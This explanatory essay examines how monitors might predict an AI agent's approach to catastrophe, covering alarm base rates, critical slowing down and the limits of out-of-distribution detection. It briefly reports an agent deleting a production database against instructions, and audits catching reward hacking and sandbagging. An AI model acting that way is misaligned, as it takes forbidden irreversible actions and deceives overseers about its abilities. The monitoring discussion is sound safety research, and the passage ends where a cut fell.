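# Predicting an AI agent's approach to catastrophe from precursor signals

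## What a warning before an unseen catastrophe has to achieve

Predicting an AI agent's approach to catastrophe means raising an alarm before the agent does something irreversible. The problem is older than AI. Ecologists and climate scientists look for signs that a lake or a fishery is about to tip into another state, and seismologists and volcanologists forecast earthquakes and eruptions. Machine-learning researchers have built programs that recognise unfamiliar inputs or try to predict from an agent's first steps whether it will fail. All of these researchers struggle most with unseen failures, which are kinds of failure absent from the data used to build the warning system.

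### Agents and the programs that watch them

In current practice, an AI agent is a large language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists browsing the internet, writing and running code, and collaborating with other agents among agents' abilities. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent with write access to a database can delete everything in it. An agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of its actions and observations in one run.

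A danger monitor is a program or procedure that watches an agent and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes an automated version that tracks behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and then either halts the agent or calls in a person. A monitor can watch the agent's actions, such as the commands it sends and the files it changes. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, in text called the chain of thought, and *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to this text outperform those that see only actions. That advantage may not last, since models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

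A monitor can also read activations, the long lists of numbers that encode a model's internal state while it computes. People cannot interpret these lists directly (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026), so monitors usually rely on a probe, a small classifier that detects one property from the numbers. In practice, developers combine these sources. A second language model now commonly reviews an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a stack with activation probes at the bottom, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

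### Failures that leave little to learn from

A system cannot learn from an irreversible failure by trial and error, because nobody can undo it. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data, and sent messages as examples of actions an agent cannot take back. Few of these are catastrophes, but some are serious. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

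An agent can't safely learn by trial and error when some mistakes are irreversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and essentially work by trying everything. They studied the goal of getting through every round without a catastrophe. The chance of doing so is the product of the chances in each round, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rounds. They proved that, in general, an algorithm with this goal either asks a mentor for help constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, but they also found conditions under which it can ask less and less often.

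The builders of a monitor face a related shortage of examples. A spam filter learns from millions of unwanted messages, but a natural example of a catastrophe becomes available only after one has happened. Builders can stage failures in a sandbox, but only those that somebody has already thought of.

Most experiments therefore measure milder, ordinary task failures, such as a booking for the wrong day or a program that does not pass its tests. Averaging blurs the difference between mild and severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score as one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, where a minor violation counts 0.25 and a severe one counts 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in one run out of a hundred scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor one in four runs out of a hundred. Because averaging hides rare disasters, they keep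 safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a violation of a hard constraint.

The milder failures may also look different from catastrophes beforehand. *CURA* (2026) presents an alarm for agents that operate a computer. It caught 61% of 28 failures on tasks involving several applications, and 22% of failures on browser tasks. It worked best when the agent floundered for a long time, and fast, quiet failures needed a separate check. Deleting a database can take one command, so there may be no floundering beforehand for a monitor to detect.

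### Hits, misses and lead time

Once a run is over, the monitor's alarm or silence falls into one of four boxes.

| | The run ended in the failure | The run was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| No alarm | Miss | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of failures that the monitor catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases on which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold, the risk score at which the alarm goes off, raises both rates. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper about computer break-ins, gives the example of calling everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also mislabels Rudolph the reindeer.

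Researchers often summarize the trade-off with one number, the AUROC, which is the probability that a monitor scores a random failing run above a random harmless one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A decent AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm, because someone still has to choose the threshold. When *CURA* applied its frozen monitor to trajectories planned by a frontier model, the AUROC was 0.717, so the monitor still ranked failing runs above harmless ones more often than chance. But at the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled.

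AUROC also doesn't measure lead time, the time or number of steps between the first alarm and the failure. Much of what is called warning is detection of a failure that is already under way or complete. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) gave language models the transcripts of finished runs and asked them to find misbehaviour. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best of them caught nearly all reward hacking (attempts to cheat on a test task) and around 80% of sandbagging (an agent hiding what it can do). This is valuable to an investigator, but it comes too late to stop anything in the run itself.

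*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) places the boundary between detection and prediction at the tool call, when an agent uses one of its tools. In a standard agent, a wrong call shows up only after execution, in logs or output checks. A probe that reads the activations just before the call can estimate its risk, and the software can then allow the call, hold it for review or block it. This prediction comes only one step ahead, which leaves time for an automatic block but allows human review only if the agent waits. Detection after execution can still limit the damage when a failure unfolds slowly. For example, an alarm that stops the agent after the first of a hundred file deletions saves the other 99 files. But detection comes too late if the first harmful action causes the whole catastrophe.

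### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of catastrophes and flags only 1% of harmless runs. Suppose also that the base rate, which is how often the failure occurs among all cases watched, is one run in 100,000. Ten million runs would then contain 100 catastrophes, and the monitor would catch 99 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless runs, which makes 99,999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in one line:

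P(catastrophe | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001

If the base rate were instead one run in 100, ten million runs would contain 100,000 catastrophes. The same monitor would catch 99,000 of them and raise 99,000 false alarms, so half of its alarms would be real. On a benchmark where the agent fails three tasks in ten, about 98% of its alarms would be real. A monitor can therefore perform very well in a test on ordinary task failures and still produce almost only false alarms when the target is a rare catastrophe.

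Axelsson considered a realistic example of a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and has two break-ins a day, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of the intrusive records at that rate, the share of real alarms falls to about 58%. If it still misses nothing but its false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. For rare events, then, reducing false alarms raises the share of real alarms far more than catching the last few cases does.

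Whether one real alarm in 1,000 is enough depends on how much damage a needless stop does. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calls a false positive an operational friction and a false negative a systemic catastrophe, and on that view a thousand short interruptions may be justified if they avert one disaster. By a simple expected-harm calculation, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile as long as the catastrophe would do more than about 1,000 times the damage of a needless stop. This calculation assumes that people keep responding to alarms, but Axelsson believed that a security officer faced with mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all.

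Layered monitoring can reduce false alarms. If a second check, as accurate as the first and independent of it, examines only the runs that the first has flagged, about one in eleven of the remaining alarms is real. A third such check raises the share to about 91%, and the three together still catch 97% of catastrophes. These figures depend heavily on the checks being independent, which is a generous assumption. A strange but harmless run may well trigger every check, and all of them may miss a catastrophe with few warning signs. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* treats such correlated errors as the most dangerous situation, for instance when people defer uncritically to a mistaken AI.

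OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories over five months, IT Brief UK reported. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate attacks by OpenAI's own testers, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. An alert rate far below 1% is evidently achievable. The absence of highest-level alerts is harder to interpret, because it could mean that no severe misbehaviour occurred or that the monitor cannot detect it. The monitor did flag every case that employees had reported separately, which is some evidence that it detects the kinds of misbehaviour employees notice.

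A kind of failure that has not yet occurred is harder to warn of than a rare one, because nobody can measure its base rate or how often a monitor would catch it. Researchers can still measure how often the monitor flags harmless runs, since those are plentiful.

### Why there might be any warning at all

If no record contains the failure, an alarm has to rest on something else, such as a general law about systems that lose stability. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes how slowly changing conditions can push a system towards a tipping point, the value at which its stable state disappears or loses stability. As the system approaches that point, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. As a result, its fluctuations tend to grow and to become more alike from one measurement to the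 next. An alarm based on this law needs no earlier example of the particular collapse, but it does require that the system fail in this way. Boettiger and Hastings stress that some systems leave a stable state purely by chance, with no slow decline to detect.

Another hope is that new failures begin as old ones did. Before an unprecedented act, an agent might collect passwords that its task does not require, or turn off a log, and those steps may have come before other failures already on record. A precursor is an observable change like these that tends to come before a failure and could help to predict it. A monitor built on shared precursors can be quite specific, which keeps false alarms down, but it misses failures that start in other ways. Axelsson warned that in intrusion detection, a more general pattern catches more variants of an attack but also flags more innocent activity.

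The least demanding basis for a warning is that a situation is unfamiliar, because this requires no theory of what the danger looks like. Axelsson describes anomaly detection as treating everything unusual as suspect. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a close relative in machine learning, recognises inputs that come from a different source than the training data. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds an algorithm on a similar principle. The agent mostly follows a default method that works well when catastrophe is impossible, and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Under the paper's assumptions, the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks towards zero. But most new situations are harmless, and a catastrophe can consist of familiar actions, such as a routine deletion command aimed at the wrong server.

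### Tests on past events and forecasts made in advance

The strength of the evidence for any of these grounds depends heavily on when the forecaster learned the outcome. A retrospective test uses events whose outcomes were already known when the method was designed or applied. A prospective test scores forecasts fixed before the events occurred.

Boettiger and Hastings showed by simulation how a retrospective test can mislead. They modelled an animal population that dies out if it falls below a threshold, and they held conditions constant so that nothing pushed the population towards a tipping point. Of 1,000 simulated populations, 266 still collapsed by chance. Like researchers studying historical collapses, they then checked the data from just before each collapse for the standard warning signs, rising variance and rising autocorrelation (the correlation between successive measurements).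 Many of the collapsed populations showed these signs more strongly than the simulated populations as a whole.

A population that reaches the threshold by chance must get there through a quick string of losses, which shows up as growing variance and autocorrelation. A forecaster watching at the time could not have used this sign to predict the collapse, because a population in that position is still pulled strongly back toward its normal size and will usually recover. The mistake is to confuse the probability of the sign given a collapse with the probability of a collapse given the sign, the same confusion that makes a 99% accurate monitor sound more trustworthy than it is. A more specific method, which fitted a mathematical model of an approaching tipping point to each record, raised no false alarms in the 266 cases, though Boettiger and Hastings do not consider it immune to the mistake.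 Experiments with many replicates avoid it because they keep the runs that did not collapse.

Retrospective tests can also overstate how well a monitor works. Axelsson doubted the low false-alarm rates from one evaluation of intrusion detectors because the developers had earlier received training data very similar to the test data.

In a prospective test, the forecaster commits to a threshold and a time window in advance, and every alarm counts, including false ones. The drawback is that the test has to wait for catastrophes to happen. If one run in 100,000 ends in catastrophe, observing thirty would take about three million runs, and nobody should be willing to let thirty happen. Researchers can partly approximate this test with old data if they exclude one entire kind of failure from the data used to build the monitor, fix the threshold, and only then score the monitor on the excluded failures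 together with all the harmless runs.

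## Theory: why a system losing stability gives signs, and when it does not

Critical slowing down can be a general warning sign because the same mathematics describes very different systems near a tipping point. Each step of the derivation relies on an assumption that a real system can violate.

### A ball in a flattening valley

Picture a ball at the bottom of a valley. Its position stands for the state of a system, such as the number of fish in a lake, and the slope of the valley stands for whatever pushes the system back to normal. The ball moves as if through honey, so it never overshoots, and its speed is proportional to the slope beneath it. Close to the bottom, almost any smooth valley is a parabola, with height k y²/2 at a distance y from the lowest point. The slope there is k y, so the ball rolls back according to

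dy/dt = −k y

The solution is y(t) = y(0) exp(−k t), so a disturbance shrinks to 37% of its original size in time 1/k. The number k is the recovery rate, and it is smaller in a flatter valley.

Small disturbances strike real systems all the time. Adding them gives

dy = −k y dt + s dW

where dW is a random push, independent of all earlier pushes, and s is the strength of the noise. Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, present this equation as the usual starting point for warning signals. Two measurable quantities follow from it.

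Suppose we measure y at regular intervals Δt. Between two measurements, the pull of the valley multiplies the old deviation by exp(−k Δt), and new pushes add an amount unrelated to it. The correlation between consecutive measurements (the lag-1 autocorrelation) is therefore exp(−k Δt).

During a very short time dt, the pull of the valley removes a fraction 2k dt of the variance, and the pushes add s² dt. The variance settles at s²/(2k), where these two effects cancel.

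If the valley flattens while the noise stays the same, both quantities rise. With measurements one time unit apart, they change as follows.

| Recovery rate k | Recovery time 1/k | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance, relative to k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.82 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 10 |

A simple system in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2026) shows why k should fall to zero at a tipping point. Its state x changes at a rate proportional to x − x³/3 − m, where m is a slowly changing condition. When m is 0, the system rests in a valley at x = 1.73. As m increases, the valley bottom and the hilltop beside it move closer together, until they merge at m = 2/3 and the valley disappears. Mathematicians call this a fold or saddle-node bifurcation. The recovery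 rate k is proportional to x² − 1 at the valley bottom, which reaches x = 1 just as the valley disappears, so k falls to zero there. The ball then rolls to another valley at x = −2. Lowering m slightly does not bring it back, because the second valley lasts until m has fallen to −2/3.

Most of the flattening in this model comes late. The recovery rate halves only when m is 71% of the way to the tipping point, and it falls to a quarter at 92%. The tenfold rise in variance comes in the last 1.4% of the approach. A monitor that triggers only on a large rise will therefore give little warning. Triggering on a doubling gives earlier warning, but the monitor must then be able to distinguish a doubling from chance variation.

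### From the equation to an alarm

Researchers usually turn these formulas into an alarm in three steps. They first subtract the slow trend from the data, because a steady drift would look like long-lasting deviations. They then calculate variance and autocorrelation inside a window that slides along the record. Finally, they test whether these values are rising, often with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every value is higher than all earlier ones and close to 0 if there is no trend.

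The length of the window is a compromise. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, note that a short window gives very uncertain estimates, while the system changes too much during a long one. The uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent measurements, and successive measurements become more alike as the system slows down. At k = 0.1, the effect of a disturbance takes about ten times as long to fade as at k = 1, so the same window holds far less independent information when the warning matters most.

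### Collapses that give no sign

A ball can leave a valley that has not flattened. Ditlevsen and Johnsen simulated a system with two valleys and kept its conditions constant. Noise eventually pushed the ball over the hill, and neither variance nor autocorrelation rose systematically beforehand. They concluded that noise also caused a series of abrupt warmings in the last ice age, though other researchers dispute this. A single shock from outside can also push the ball out. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, give the example of a sudden, dramatic increase in fishing that pushes a population past its threshold.

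Many real collapses probably combine a shallower valley with a chance push. *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* (2015) describes all tipping in randomly disturbed systems as partly noise-induced. In a model from *Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (2011), the valley becomes shallower and then deeper again, and noise triggers most jumps while the valley is shallow. Clear signs come before only some jumps, but the signs are unmistakable when averaged over many. The average helps explain the mechanism, but it does not help a monitor warn of a particular jump. At best, the monitor can report that the system has become easier to tip.

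A system can also fail because conditions change too fast. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, describe a valley that keeps its shape but slides sideways at speed r. A ball at distance y behind the bottom moves toward it at speed k y, so it keeps pace with the valley when it trails by r/k. If the ball escapes at a distance R from the bottom, the valley can safely move only at speeds below k R. With k = 0.5 and R = 2, the limit is 1. At a speed of 0.9 the ball trails by 1.8 and stays in the valley, but at 1.1 it would have to trail by 2.2, so it escapes. The recovery rate k is the same throughout, so there is nothing for the usual indicators to detect. With a steady drift, however, some of these failures are ordinary tipping points to an observer who moves with the valley, and Ashwin and colleagues expect similar methods to work there.

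Fast change in conditions can also hide the signs of an ordinary fold. Clarke and colleagues varied the ratio of their system's response time to the time over which conditions change. Variance and autocorrelation distinguished approaching folds from stable runs only when this ratio was below about 0.1 with the best choice of window, or below 0.01 with a poor one. When conditions change faster, the system lags behind its resting point, and the record is too short to measure its fluctuations.

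Some systems never settle into a stable equilibrium. A chaotic population fluctuates irregularly even without outside disturbances, and a small change in conditions can abruptly end the pattern. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes a model by Hastings and Wysham in which three species in a food chain migrate between six patches. A slight increase in environmental randomness wipes out the top predator, but neither the variance nor the skew (lopsidedness) of any population changes as the system nears the threshold. In another chaotic model, by Schreiber, variance falls and autocorrelation rises before the prey die out.

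Ditlevsen and Johnsen argued that a rise in only one of the two indicators cannot count as a sign of an approaching tipping point, since both formulas contain the same k. This rule is sound for a fold with constant noise, and it would remove many false alarms. But it would also dismiss a real warning, the rise in autocorrelation before the collapse in Schreiber's model.

Even when a valley flattens, a monitor may miss it by measuring the wrong variable. In a system with several variables, the valley can flatten from north to south but stay steep from east to west, so someone who records only the east-west position will see no change. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) found this problem in simple ecological models. In one with juveniles, adults and predators, the signs appeared only when the disturbances struck the juveniles, and then only in the number of juveniles. To choose what to measure,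 a forecaster needs the detailed mathematics of the approaching collapse, and Boerlijst and colleagues observe that this knowledge often comes only after the collapse.

### Signs that no collapse follows

The same formulas also predict warning signs when a valley flattens and then recovers. *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues, 2013) examines such changes. In one of its models, which Boettiger and colleagues reproduce, grazing gradually reduces a prey population with no tipping point. The restoring pull still weakens in the middle of the change, so variance and autocorrelation rise to a smooth peak and then fall. While they are rising, a forecaster cannot tell this change from the approach to a fold. Slowing down also comes before some harmless changes of behaviour, such as when a steady state gives way to regular oscillations that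 grow gradually from zero.

Changing noise can also produce false signs. If s doubles, the variance s²/2k quadruples, even though the valley is as steep as before. The autocorrelation does not change, because its formula does not include s, and this is the best reason to check both. Stronger noise still adds some danger, because it makes a chance jump more likely. The autocorrelation can also mislead, because its derivation assumes that each push is independent of the last. If the disturbances become longer-lasting, the autocorrelation can rise even when the valley has not changed.

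In short records, chance can produce a convincing trend. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a stable system and found rising autocorrelation with a Kendall's τ of 0.7. Standard significance tests do little to rule out such trends, because they assume independent values and neighbouring windows share most of their data. With enough data, they give a "significant" result whether or not there is a real signal. Filling gaps in a record by interpolation also adds artificial autocorrelation.

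Boettiger and Hastings measured how often the method fails on three records: a simulated population, water fleas that experimenters had driven towards a crash, and an Antarctic ice core. They fitted two equations to each record, one with a constant recovery rate and one approaching a fold, and generated 500 artificial records from each equation. They then compared the usual variance trend with a more demanding method, which tests which of the two equations makes the data more probable. The table gives the share of approaching collapses that each method detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

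| Record | Data points | Variance trend | Comparison of equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

A method that flags 5% of collapses and 5% of stable records provides no information. Raising the variance trend's hit rate to 90% raised its false-alarm rate to between 49% and 93%. The test was favourable, because every collapse was a fold, the one kind that the indicators assume. The perfect score on the ice core is limited in the same way, because it shows only that 121 points are enough to separate these two equations, and a real system might follow neither.

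### When conditions rise and fall in cycles

The valley picture assumes a single resting point, but many systems follow the seasons or other regular cycles. Suerhoff and colleagues studied a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a slow, regular force that pushes it back and forth between them. In this case, the system fails when the force weakens so much that the ball stops switching and stays in one valley.

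The standard measure of a cycle's stability is the Floquet multiplier, the factor by which a small deviation grows or shrinks over one full cycle. It should approach 1 as the cycle loses stability. But when the force changes slowly, the ball spends nearly all its time in steep parts of the valleys, where deviations die out quickly, so the multiplier becomes exponentially small. Random fluctuations then make any rise towards 1 practically impossible to detect.

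Suerhoff and colleagues instead tracked when in each cycle the ball jumps. A valley disappears once the force passes a fixed threshold. A weaker force passes it closer to its peak, so the jumps come later in the cycle as the force weakens and the failure approaches. In their model, the valley disappears 56 degrees before the peak when the force has amplitude 1.2, and 18 degrees before it when the amplitude is 0.7. At an amplitude of 2/3, the force only just reaches the threshold at its peak.

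They simulated 1,000 runs of about eleven cycles each and trained a classifier on four trends: the timing of the jumps, the spread of that timing, the variance and the autocorrelation. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of breakdowns it predicted and the share of harmless runs it correctly left unflagged, was 0.873. Dropping the timing trend lowered this by four percentage points, and dropping any other trend lowered it by 0.6 points or less. The classifier was trained on the same kind of breakdown it was tested on and used all the data up to the first missed jump, so the score is weak evidence of how well it would predict other kinds of breakdown or how early it could warn. The timing indicator also lacks some of the generality that made critical slowing down attractive, because it works only for someone who already knows that the system jumps and what drives it.

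### Does a sudden collapse rule out a warning?

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, make a much broader claim. They study systems that reinforce whatever is already common, such as a language model that gradually loses variety as it trains repeatedly on its own outputs. They prove that many such systems collapse discontinuously, losing a large amount of variety at once when the feedback reaches a critical strength. They conclude that variance and autocorrelation give no advance warning, because critical slowing down supposedly requires a continuous transition.

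That conclusion does not follow, because the fold is also discontinuous and is the textbook case of slowing down. In the model of Clarke and colleagues, the ball drops from x = 1 to x = −2. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) explains that the system has to jump to a distant state and that its recovery time grows without limit beforehand. Truong and Truong make an exception for folds, but they classify them as continuous. For the general statement that discontinuous transitions show no slowing down, they cite a paper by Guttal and Jayaprakash whose title describes changing skewness as "an early warning signal of regime shifts in ecosystems".

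The paper's first theorem suggests the opposite. It gives the factor that multiplies a small deviation from an even spread of outputs at each step. This factor equals the feedback strength divided by its critical value. At half the critical strength, a deviation shrinks by half per step. At 90% it shrinks by a tenth, and at the threshold it no longer shrinks. If disturbances are small and independent, the factor is also the lag-1 autocorrelation, and the variance would grow about 38-fold between 50% and 99% of the critical strength. This is critical slowing down, and a monitor could look for it in the shares of the different outputs.

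Their argument would be stronger if it relied on chance disturbances. Just below the threshold, the varied state and the collapsed state can both exist, so a large enough disturbance could cause the collapse early. Truong and Truong observed this coexistence in a small neural network from 97% of the critical strength upwards. But by their formula, the autocorrelation would already be 0.97 by then. Other systems do jump long before their local stability weakens. In some models of vegetation, one patch of land that changes state can convert its neighbours, so the change spreads across the whole landscape even though each patch on its own is still far from its fold. Boettiger and colleagues list this among the collapses that happen without slowing down. Whether there is a warning therefore depends on whether the restoring pull weakens before the jump, which cannot be inferred from the size of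 the jump.

### What an AI agent would need

The theory can apply to an AI agent only if the agent has a stable state, meaning a normal pattern of behaviour that it returns to after a disturbance. Suppose a coding agent works on a large project for several days. A confusing error message sends it off course, and after a few steps it returns to its plan. The number of steps would be its recovery time. An agent that completes a short task and stops may never have a stable state.

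The disturbances would have to be small and frequent, like the ordinary variation in what tools return. Testers could also introduce harmless disturbances on purpose and time the agent's recovery directly instead of inferring it from variance. But a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, if it redirects the agent at once, acts like a single large shock, which gives no sign beforehand.

The agent's ability to recover would also have to weaken slowly. Mistaken notes accumulating in its memory might cause this, but a sudden change of model or permissions would be too fast. If the limits in Clarke and colleagues' model applied to agents, an agent that recovers in five steps would need conditions to change over at least 50 steps, or 500 if the window were poorly chosen.

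Finally, the monitor would need a measurable variable that reflects the weakening. Distance from the plan might work, but an agent could keep to its plan while becoming steadily less careful about which files it deletes. The result of Boerlijst and colleagues is a serious problem here, because nobody has a mathematical description of an agent that would identify the right variable in advance.

Agents have an advantage over lakes because developers can run many copies of them. Clarke and colleagues found that comparing many places at one moment still gave some warning when conditions changed about as fast as the system could respond. That was roughly ten times faster than the rate at which a single record over time still gave warning. The places had to be largely independent, and the warning vanished when they were strongly linked. Comparing copies of an agent on separate tasks might give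 similar warning, unless they share a memory or copy one another's work.

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes stress that these signals reveal an approach to instability but not the timing, size or nature of the change that follows. After a correct alarm, an operator could still pause the agent, but would not know which failure to look for before restarting it.

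## Theory: what can be learned about a danger never met

Critical slowing down can warn only of failures that follow a gradual loss of stability. Where it doesn't apply, a monitor can still check whether the current situation resembles any on record. Theorists have worked out when a program can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs by training only on familiar ones, and when an agent can avoid catastrophe by asking for help in unfamiliar situations.

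### Learning from one side only

An ordinary classifier trains on examples of everything it must tell apart, but an OOD detector trains only on examples from one familiar source. Later inputs come from a mixture of that source and an unfamiliar one, and the detector must accept the familiar inputs and reject the rest without being told what the unfamiliar source produces or how often. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) points out that when the detector's only output is accept or reject, this amounts to learning from positive examples only.

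Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, made the problem precise. If a share α of the inputs is unfamiliar, the risk of a rule is

risk = (1 − α) × (share of familiar inputs rejected) + α × (share of unfamiliar inputs accepted)

Learnability is defined here for a family of possible pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar source of data. The family is learnable if a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable risk on every pair as its training data grow, at a rate fixed in advance. This standard is demanding because the training data look the same whichever unfamiliar source turns up later.

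### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap

Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar ones between 0.5 and 1.5. A value between 0.5 and 1 can come from either source. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, accepting the whole overlap gives a risk of 0.05 and rejecting it gives 0.45. If nine in ten are unfamiliar, the two risks swap. The training data are identical in both cases, so the algorithm must use the same rule in both. Whatever it does with the overlap, its risk is at least 0.2 above the best possible in one of the two cases, and more training data does not lower that minimum.

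Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the family of all possible pairs, whatever set of rules it chooses from, as long as the set offers a real choice. The problem remains when performance is measured by AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose familiar inputs take the values A and B equally often. If every unfamiliar input is an A, ranking B as the more familiar value gives an AUROC of 0.75, and the opposite ranking gives 0.25. If every unfamiliar input is a B, the two scores swap, and nothing in the training data shows which ranking to choose.

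For a danger monitor, overlap means that a catastrophe can begin with a step that also occurs in harmless runs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) notes that some overlapping families become learnable if α is known in advance. But if the unfamiliar inputs are unseen failures, α is the base rate of those failures, which nobody can measure.

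### When they never overlap

Learning can be impossible even when in-distribution and OOD data don't overlap. In ordinary classification, enough data will lead to a nearly optimal rule if the rules come from a set with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension measures the set's flexibility as the largest number of points that its rules can divide in every possible way. Fang and colleagues show that this guarantee fails in OOD detection if every point is rejected by at least one rule in the set and there is no limit on how many points a rule can accept. For standard neural networks, OOD detection is learnable across all non-overlapping pairs of in-distribution and OOD data only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

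They conjectured that learning would succeed if a set of rules with finite VC dimension contained a perfect rule for every pair. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this and showed that a free choice of rules does not help, because no algorithm can keep its expected risk below α(1 − α) for all non-overlapping pairs. When half the inputs are unfamiliar, that limit is 0.25, compared with an expected risk of 0.5 from tossing a coin.

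Suppose a monitor records how many gigabytes an agent writes to disk in each job, and the training data are 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8. The next job writes 5.5. Whether the monitor should reject this value depends on what its builder assumes.

- If the builder assumes only that familiar and unfamiliar values never coincide, the one rule that can never accept an unfamiliar value accepts exactly 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8. It would reject nearly every future job, including the harmless ones.
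- If unfamiliar values always lie more than 0.6 from anything the familiar source can produce, the monitor can safely accept everything within 0.6 of a training value. It accepts 1.4 to 4.6 and 6.4 to 8.6, and rejects 5.5.
- If the familiar values fill an interval without gaps, the monitor can safely accept everything from 2 to 8, including 5.5.

The same five numbers support opposite verdicts on 5.5, and only the assumption decides between them.

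The assumptions also determine how much data the monitor needs. If the familiar values fill an interval and no two observed values are exactly equal, a new familiar value falls outside the range of n earlier ones with probability 2/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. This probability is 1 in 3 after five jobs and 1 in 500 after 999.

Assuming a gap gives a similar guarantee only if the familiar range is limited. A range of 10 gigabytes divides into 17 cells no wider than 0.6 gigabytes, and one training value is enough to accept its whole cell. After 1,000 jobs, the expected share of familiar values that land in an empty cell is at most about 0.6%. But if the range has no limit, familiar values could fall in any number of cells, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every source. Tracking more quantities also requires far more cells. For a monitor that tracked ten such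 quantities, the same argument would need at least 17¹⁰ cells, or about two trillion.

Garov and Chaudhuri focus on this difference. They call a family uniformly learnable if a single number of examples, fixed in advance, is enough for every source. In a non-uniformly learnable family, the algorithm always finds a good rule eventually, but the number of examples it needs depends on the source. Several cases that seem impossible under the uniform standard are learnable under the non-uniform one.

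| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable at all? | Can anyone state the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size | Yes | Only if the familiar range has a known limit |
| A known limit on how abruptly one of the two densities changes | Yes | Only if the familiar range has a known limit |
| Familiar region without dents or holes, two or more dimensions | No | No |
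| The same, with familiar data spread continuously | Yes | No |

The fourth row may be surprising, since the same assumption worked well on a line. Garov and Chaudhuri give the example of a disc with 99% or more of the familiar inputs exactly on its edge. The safe rule accepts the polygon spanned by the training points, which touches the edge only at those points. Almost every new familiar input therefore lies outside the polygon, however many examples the program has seen.

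Fang and colleagues found an exact condition for the more realistic case of a finite number of possible familiar sources. For each familiar source, some single rule must be nearly optimal both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar source that might accompany it. If this holds and the inputs are bounded, the excess risk after n examples shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. They think images with clearly different content and style can meet such conditions, but they warn against expecting a detector that works everywhere.

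These theorems concern the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks partly because nobody there deliberately picks the hardest unfamiliar source. This is somewhat reassuring about accidents, but an attacker may pick that source. The most useful assumption is that there is a gap between normal behaviour and unseen failures, and a builder cannot verify this from normal behaviour alone.

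### Why improbable does not mean anomalous

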